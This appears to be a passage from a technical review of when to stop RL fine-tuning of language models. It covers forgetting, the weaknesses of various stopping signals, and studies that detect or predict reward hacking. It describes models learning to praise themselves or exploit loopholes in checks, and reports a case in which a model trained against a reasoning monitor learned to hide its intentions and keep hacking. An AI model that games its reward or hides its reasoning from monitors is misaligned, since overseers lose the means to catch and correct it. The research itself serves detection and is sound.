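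*One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) extends the result to physics, chemistry and biology. Training on one problem built to combine several subjects worked better than training on any single natural problem. So in RL with checkable rewards, the number of passes over the prompts is a very poor guide to whether training has gone on too long.

### New abilities or more reliable old ones

Researchers disagree about whether long reinforcement learning teaches a model to solve new problems or makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. They usually test this with pass@k, the chance of solving a problem at least once in k attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

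Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 1% of the time, and training raises the success rate to 50% on the first and lowers it to 0 on the second. With one attempt per problem, the trained model averages 25% and the base model 1%. With 256 attempts, the base model has a 92% chance of solving each problem, while the trained model is almost certain to solve the first but never solves the second, so it averages 50%.

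*What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) reviews studies in which trained models solve more problems than their base models when given one attempt per problem, but fewer when given many. In one study, problems that only the trained model solved made up 0–1% of AIME 2024 and MATH500, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The review gives two explanations for why trained models fail on some problems that base models can solve. Small groups of sampled answers may not include the rare correct answers to hard prompts, and training may reinforce whatever the base model was already most likely to produce.

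ProRL is the main evidence on the other side. Khatri and colleagues say it found solution strategies beyond the base model's abilities after unusually long training. Liu and colleagues argue that some apparent limits come from sampling too few answers rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

Whether training adds new abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable affects how long to continue a run and which checkpoint to keep. If it only makes existing abilities more reliable, the base model limits what training can achieve, and a better base model may help more than additional steps. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, the method with the best single-answer score on MATH500 solved 92.6% of the problems within 64 attempts, while another method solved 94.8%. A developer who plans to sample many answers and check them might prefer the second model.

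### Forgetting in SFT and in reinforcement learning

Long training can also make a model lose abilities that the new task does not use. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared how much models forget under SFT and GRPO with a checkable reward and no KL penalty. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions or using software tools, then tested it on six unrelated benchmarks. They trained dozens of models with different settings for each method and compared the best trade-offs between learning and forgetting.

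Scores on the unrelated benchmarks hardly changed as the model learned the new task with GRPO, but they fell substantially with SFT. The drop was greatest when the new task was mathematics, where even small gains came with a sharp loss on those benchmarks. The same pattern appeared with a robot-control model.

The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the starting model and the trained one, measured on prompts from the new task. This is forward KL, which averages over the starting model's answers, whereas the KL penalty in RLHF averages over the policy's answers. Forward KL is large when the trained model no longer gives answers that the starting model often gave.

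For example, suppose a starting model gives correct answer A 60% of the time, correct answer B 30% and a wrong answer 10%. Both methods reduce the wrong answer to 1%:

| Training | A | B | Wrong | Forward KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, which rewards A and B equally | 66% | 33% | 1% | 0.14 |
| SFT on examples that all use B | 1% | 98% | 1% | 2.33 |

The two models are equally accurate, but the SFT model has moved much further from the starting model. Reinforcement learning changes how likely the model is to give answers it already gives, while SFT shifts it towards whatever the examples contain.

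In a small image-classification task, forward KL explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of how much the network's weights had changed explained at most 58%. In the language models, forward KL explained 71%. For the image task, Shenfeld and colleagues also calculated which correct labels would require the least movement. SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so the choice of answers mattered more than the algorithm.

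Lai and colleagues (2025) also found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting, but attributed this to its use of wrong answers as negative examples. To separate the two explanations, Shenfeld and colleagues tested one method that trains only on the model's own correct answers and another that trains on both good and bad answers from outside sources. The first behaved like GRPO and the second like SFT, which supports their view that training on the model's own answers reduces forgetting.

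This comparison holds performance on the new task equal and does not follow one run for thousands of steps. It covers models of moderate size, and the researchers do not know whether the relationship holds for the largest ones. Reinforcement learning may cause less forgetting than SFT for the same gain and still cause more with every step that moves the policy further from its starting point. The comparison is therefore compatible with the InstructGPT result, in which the smallest model fell below GPT-3 on two benchmarks when OpenAI doubled its PPO run.

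## Tests of signals for when to stop

Researchers can find where a run's quality peaked by training past that point and measuring quality throughout. A developer in the middle of a run must use the signals available at that step to decide whether to stop. The signals that are easiest to get come from the training program itself, and they are the least useful for this decision.

### What the signals cost and how they behave

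| Signal | Cost | Before the peak | After the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss | None | Falls in DPO, no steady trend in PPO | The same as before |
| Proxy reward | None | Rises | Keeps rising |
| KL divergence | Low, and already paid if the run has a KL penalty | Grows | Keeps growing, with nothing to mark the peak |
| Answer length | None | Often rises | Often keeps rising if the reward model favours long answers |
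| Second reward model | Separate comparisons, another model to train, and the scoring | Rises with the first model's score | Falls behind the first model's score, unless both models share the flaw |
| Benchmark scores | Computing time to write and mark the answers | Rise or hold steady | Often fall, but can hold steady if the marking rewards the same flaw |
| Human win rate | The highest, and slow | Rises | Falls if the raters can see the flaw |

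PPO's loss is uninformative because the program computes advantages that average about zero in each batch, so the loss starts each step near zero however good the policy has become. DPO's loss falls during the run, but it had little relation to quality in experiments by Rafailov and colleagues.

KL divergence cannot show where the peak is either, because gold scores peaked at different KL distances with different reward models. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* points out that a policy can also adopt a flattering tone, which the reward model may overrate, with only a small increase in KL.

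Answer length can reveal one known flaw in reward models, a bias toward longer answers. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) tracked length during PPO and found that policies trained against an ordinary reward model wrote much longer answers than policies trained against one modified to ignore irrelevant features. GPT-4, used as a judge, also judged the ordinary policies' answers to be markedly worse late in training. But a longer answer may be more complete, so length alone cannot show when answer quality peaked.

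Evaluator stress tests, which the survey also describes, cover more surface features. They change an answer's formatting, separately damage its content, and compare how much each change moves the reward model's score. If the formatting change moves the score more at some checkpoint, a recent rise in reward probably does not reflect better answers.

Using a second reward model to decide when to stop can end training too early, because its scores may diverge from the first model's well before quality falls, as in Anthropic's test with split preference data.

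### Stopping after two falls in a row

Benchmark scores and human win rates measure quality more directly, but they fluctuate, so a developer needs a rule for telling a real decline from chance. In *EvalStop*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) propose a simple rule for cloud platforms that train models for many customers on shared GPUs. The platform evaluates each job at regular intervals. If the score falls twice in a row, it ends the job, frees the GPUs and keeps the best checkpoint.

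The researchers tested this rule only in simulation, without training any models. The main test had 200 jobs, 80% of them RLHF. For 60% of the RLHF jobs, the simulator drew an evaluation curve that peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through the run and then declined. In the other 40%, quality rose until the end. The simulator added random noise to the scores, and the rules' inputs did not identify which jobs would decline.

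In the table, precision is the share of stopped jobs that were declining jobs, and recall is the share of declining jobs that the rule stopped. False alarms are the share of other jobs that the rule stopped.

| Rule | Precision | Recall | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two consecutive falls in the evaluation score | 98.3% | 99.3% | 1.5% |
| Training loss has levelled off | 57.0% | 38.3% | 24.7% |
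| Stop every RLHF job at 65% of its planned length | 57.1% | 100% | 64.5% |

The published false-alarm rates understate how often healthy RLHF jobs are wrongly stopped. A rule that stops every RLHF job must stop 100% of the healthy ones, but its published rate is 64.5%. That figure is possible only if the count also includes other kinds of fine-tuning job, which the rule never stops. By the same arithmetic, EvalStop wrongly stopped about 2.3% of healthy RLHF jobs, which is still very few.

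The simulator's design largely determined the ranking. Its training loss levelled off at the same point in healthy and declining runs, so no rule based on loss could separate them well. Its evaluation score was the true quality plus independent noise, so the results show that counting falls in the score works when the evaluation has no systematic error. They are not evidence that real evaluations meet this condition, or that 60% of real RLHF runs decline. Zhang and colleagues say the main test still missing is to replay the rule on real training logs.

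The rule's precision and recall fell gradually as noise in the scores increased. When the noise had a standard deviation of 0.05, precision was 91% and recall was 89%. At 0.12, which is larger than the smallest simulated declines, precision was 81% and recall was 70%. Precision also depends on how common declining runs are, and it was 89% when only 20% of the RLHF jobs declined.

The simulation doesn't include healthy runs that simply level off, and the rule would often stop such runs. If quality is constant and the noise is independent, any three consecutive scores are equally likely to come in any of six orders, so the chance that they show two falls in a row is one in six. The chance of this happening at least once in a run is 52% with 6 evaluations, 77% with 10 and 97% with 20. Stopping a run that has levelled off does little harm, because further training would have gained nothing. But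 a run that is still improving slowly looks much the same, and stopping it loses real progress.

Detection can also come late, even when recall is high. In the main test, the platform evaluated each RLHF job after every 15% of its planned length, so a job that peaks at 65% shows its first fall at 75% and its second at 90%. The next table shows when the second fall appears for such a job, ignoring noise, and how much computing EvalStop saved across the platform.

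| Time between evaluations, as a share of the run | Second fall, for a peak at 65% | Planned computing saved |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 75% | 24.1% |
| 10% | 80% or 90% | 14.8% |
| 15% | 90% | 9.9% |
| 20% | 100% | 4.8% |
| 30% | Never | 0.7% |

The number of falls to wait for has a similar effect. At 15% intervals, the rule stopped 93 jobs when it waited for two falls, 57 when it waited for three and only 2 when it waited for four, because few jobs had four evaluations left after their peak. Frequent evaluation makes it possible to wait for more falls, but it also makes two falls more likely to occur by chance. Zhang and colleagues report the computing saved at each interval but not the false alarms.

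### Dating the start of reward hacking

To test a reward-hacking detector on real training, researchers need to know when the hacking began, which nobody knows in an ordinary run. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a flaw into the reward so that they could tell when the hacking started. In rubric-based RL, a language model judge scores each answer against a written list of criteria.

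The researchers added a bonus of 0.5 to the judge's score whenever an answer had a chosen feature, such as particular words or praise for itself. The policy was trained on the total, while they also recorded the score without the bonus. They define the start of hacking, or onset, by two measures:

- the average gap between the two scores, which equals 0.5 times the share of answers with the feature
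- the share of high-scoring answers that have the feature

For example, if 20% of the answers at some step have the feature, the gap is 0.1. Onset is the first step at which both smoothed measures pass their thresholds. Because any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, the researchers used 12 pairs of thresholds, took the most common result as the onset and reported the full range.

They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on instruction-following tasks (VerInstruct) and health questions (HealthBench), with four features on each. Hacking appeared in six of the eight runs. The last column gives estimates from the best detector, which is described below.

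| Tasks | Feature that earned the bonus | Onset step (range) | Detector's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Certain words | 116 (115–161) | 132 |
| Instructions | A fixed output format | 301 (301–443) | 383 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 482 |
| Health | Phrases that bless the user | 68 (68–79) | 75 |
| Health | Certain words | 91 (91–95) | 86 |
| Health | Self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 454 |

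All six runs used the same model, algorithm and bonus size, but exploitation began anywhere from step 68 to step 478. A number of steps small enough to avoid exploitation of one flaw may therefore be far too large for another. On each set of tasks, the policy exploited a feature sooner if that feature had appeared more often in good answers than in bad ones during the first 60 steps. Training that reinforces good answers also reinforces the features that tend to appear in them. Six runs are limited evidence for this pattern, but it also held when the researchers changed the size of the bonus.

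The best detector was a language-model agent with tools for searching and analysing the training log. It had the prompts, answers, criteria and total scores, but not the scores without the bonus. It compared early answers with late ones, formed a hypothesis about what had changed, measured it and narrowed down the step at which the change began. Its estimates missed the onset ranges by a total of 11 steps over the six runs.

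General coding agents misplaced the onset of hacking by 80 to 329 steps in total. One placed the start of self-praise on the health questions at step 158 instead of 460. Two simpler monitors, which examined each step separately, missed the hacking entirely in three of the six runs. A fluent answer with a little self-praise looks normal by itself, and the trend is visible only across many steps.

This comparison covers only runs in which hacking occurred, so it does not measure false alarms. The agent also had the whole log, including the late answers in which the feature was common. The agent can help a developer choose a checkpoint to return to after a run, but a monitor running at step 120 would have much less data to compare.

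### Predicting the start before training

Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, try to predict the onset of reward hacking before a run begins. They define onset as the first step at which at least half of the answers are hacks. They collected 325 reinforcement learning runs on coding problems, which produced more than 19 million answers and took about 9,000 GPU-hours. The rewards were checkable, but the researchers left loopholes in the checks so that a model could earn full reward without solving the problem.

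The step at which reward hacking began depended on how often the model hacked before training, the order of the prompts, the learning rate and the number of answers per prompt. It also varied between repeats of the same recipe. Deng and colleagues therefore predict a distribution of onset steps instead of a single number.

For each prompt, their simulator tracks the probabilities that the model's answer is correct, a hack, or something else. At every simulated step, it draws answers from these probabilities and then adjusts them for all the prompts, because a model rewarded for hacking one problem may become more likely to hack others. The simulator learns the size of these effects from a few real runs.

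In the main test, the researchers fitted the simulator to 10 runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, then predicted when hacking would start for eight new recipes with a 4-billion-parameter model. The predicted median was off by 11.3% on average. When they instead used five real runs of each recipe to predict the median of five others, the error was 23.5%. Repeats evidently vary a lot by chance, so a developer who has seen one run start hacking at step 200 can't assume that the next will be safe until then.

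A cautious developer would care more about an early onset than about the median. The simulator estimated the 20th percentile, the step by which one run in five has reached onset, only slightly more accurately than the five real runs did (an error score of 0.079 against 0.083).

The researchers also used the simulator to choose among orders of the same prompts. In real training, the four orders they selected reached onset 96.6% later on average than four baseline orders, and produced slightly more correct answers before onset (a relative gain of 4.7%). But the baselines included a random order, one that put hack-prone prompts first and one that put easy prompts first, so 96.6% is not the improvement over random order. The easy-first order reached onset earlier than many of the others, perhaps because it left the hard prompts, which have few correct answers to compete with the hacks, until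 late in training.

Hacking also began earlier when the policy generated more answers per prompt. A hack that the policy uses 1% of the time appears in 15% of groups of 16 answers but in 47% of groups of 64. So although larger groups help a policy find rare correct answers in long runs, they also help it find loopholes.

These predictions are for a model trained on the same pool of prompts, where the loopholes are known and a program recognizes the hacks. The definition of onset is also better for comparing recipes than for deciding when to stop, because half of the answers are already hacks at onset.

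### Reading the reward model's internal representations

Some detectors use the reward model's internal representation of an answer instead of its score. *InfoRM* (2024) introduced a reward model that compresses each answer into a short list of numbers before scoring it. The model is trained to keep information that predicts people's preferences and is penalized for keeping anything else. Miao and colleagues, who later extended this work, used lists of 128 or 256 numbers.

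Answers from the SFT model form a cloud of points in this space. When a policy starts hacking, its answers land far outside the cloud. Miao and colleagues measure this with the Mahalanobis distance, which takes into account how widely the SFT answers spread in each direction:

$$D^2 = (s-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (s-\mu)$$

Here s is the list of numbers for the new answer, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the lists for the SFT answers. If the SFT answers have a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 0.1 in another, a shift of 1 unit from the mean adds 0.01 to D² in the first direction and 100 in the second.

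If the SFT answers roughly follow a normal distribution with 128 dimensions, their average D² is 128, and only 1% exceed about 168. The detector measures the share of the policy's answers above that limit. This share should start near 1%. In experiments with four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, it stayed low early in training and then rose sharply. *InfoRM* used a simpler measure, based on the distance from clusters of the policy's answers to the nearest SFT answers, which also changed abruptly when outliers appeared.

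The researchers also used the share of outliers to stop runs early. With a Llama 2 model and an ordinary reward model, GPT-4 preferred answers from the policy stopped this way to those from a full run, with or without a KL penalty. Unlike EvalStop's test, this one used real training, but it was small, and GPT-4 replaced human raters throughout. GPT-4 also decided which answers counted as hacks, looking for heavy repetition, needless refusals and irrelevant content. The evidence is therefore good for obvious failures, but it does not show that subtly flattering answers would be outliers.

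The method worked only with the compressed representation, because in an ordinary reward model outliers did not reliably indicate reward hacking. A developer who trains against an ordinary model would therefore have to train a second, InfoRM-style model as the monitor. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* lists several related methods that look for shortcuts in the reward model's last layers, all of which need access to its internal values.

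*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) finds a direction in the policy's activations that corresponds to taking shortcuts and tracks it through reinforcement learning on coding problems. The direction hardly changed during training (cosine similarity of at least 0.99, where 1 means identical), so a developer could extract it from the base model and use it for every checkpoint.

### When the stopping signal becomes a proxy

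Choosing a checkpoint by its score is also a form of optimization. If 20 checkpoints are equally good and each score has a standard error of 2 points, the highest score will be about 3.7 points above the true value on average. If the developer picks the best of 600 checkpoints from 30 runs, the excess is about 6 points. Scoring the chosen checkpoint again on new prompts removes this bias, because the chance error in the first score does not carry over to the second.

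New prompts do not help if the evaluation itself favours the flaw. Wang, Hao and colleagues tested their models on Arena-Hard, a benchmark on which a language model compares answers, and on IFBench, which tests whether answers follow precise instructions:

| Model | IFBench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 31.7 | 10.3 |
| Trained without a bonus | 33.3 | 8.5 |
| Trained with a bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 10.5 |

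A developer who chose the model with the highest Arena-Hard score would have picked the one that had learned to praise itself, although it had become much worse at following instructions. Wang and colleagues suspect that the benchmark's judge shares some of the preferences that the model had learned to exploit. OpenAI had a similar problem with GPT-4o, when it used users' ratings both as a reward signal and as a measure in its A/B tests.

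The danger is much greater when the model is trained on the signal. Choosing among 20 checkpoints can only favour flaws that have already appeared, whereas thousands of updates on the signal can create new ones. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes an experiment in coding environments where a monitor with access to the model's written reasoning caught more hacking than one with access only to its actions. When the researchers made the monitor's verdict part of the reward, the model learned to hide its intentions and continued to hack.

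Miao and colleagues also use their detector in training, by adding a penalty for distance from the SFT answers. This keeps the share of outliers low, but it would do so even if the policy had learned to exploit a flaw in the reward model with answers close to the SFT answers. A developer who adopts such a penalty therefore needs another signal for deciding when to stop. GPT-4's comparisons, which were not part of the reward, are better evidence that the penalty helps. On harmlessness prompts, GPT-4 preferred the Llama 2 policy trained with the penalty in 39% of comparisons and the one trained without it in 16%.

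### A worked stopping rule

Suppose a developer evaluates a policy every 50 steps on 600 new prompts. A judge not used in training compares each answer with the starting model's. With 600 comparisons, the win rate has a standard error of about 2 percentage points. The numbers below are invented, and the developer cannot see the true win rates.

| Step | True win rate | Measured win rate | Average of the last three |
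|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 54 | 55 | – |
| 100 | 58 | 57 | – |
| 150 | 61 | 63 | 58.3 |
| 200 | 63 | 62 | 60.7 |
| 250 | 64 | 61 | 62.0 |
| 300 | 64 | 66 | 63.0 |
| 350 | 63 | 63 | 63.3 |
| 400 | 61 | 62 | 63.7 |
| 450 | 58 | 56 | 60.3 |

EvalStop's rule would end this run at step 250, after the measured win rate fell from 63 to 62 and then to 61. Both drops were due to chance, since true quality was still rising. The rule would keep the checkpoint from step 150, whose true win rate of 61 is 3 points below that of the best models.

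A slower rule is to stop when the average of the last three scores is at least 3 points below its highest value so far. The standard error is about 1.2 points for an average of three scores and about 1.6 for the difference between two separate averages, so a 3-point drop is unlikely to be chance in any single comparison. A run with many more evaluations needs a larger margin because there are more comparisons. This rule has no proven guarantee, unlike the one for small environments.

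Here the average peaks at 63.7 and falls to 60.3 at step 450, which ends the run. The run is 200 steps longer than under EvalStop's rule, or about 18 hours longer at the 330 seconds per step that Meta reported for its largest Llama 2-Chat model. If the developer saved a checkpoint at every evaluation, the decline after step 300 wastes only computing time.

The developer still has to choose which checkpoint to keep. The highest single score, 66 at step 300, is probably inflated by luck, and the average peaks late because it covers the previous 100 steps. So the developer tests the checkpoints from steps 250, 300 and 350 on 2,400 new prompts, which reduces the standard error to about 1 point. They score 64.6, 63.8 and 62.7. The first two scores are too close to tell apart, so the developer keeps the checkpoint from step 250, which has had less training against the reward model. Before release,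 people compare its answers with the starting model's.
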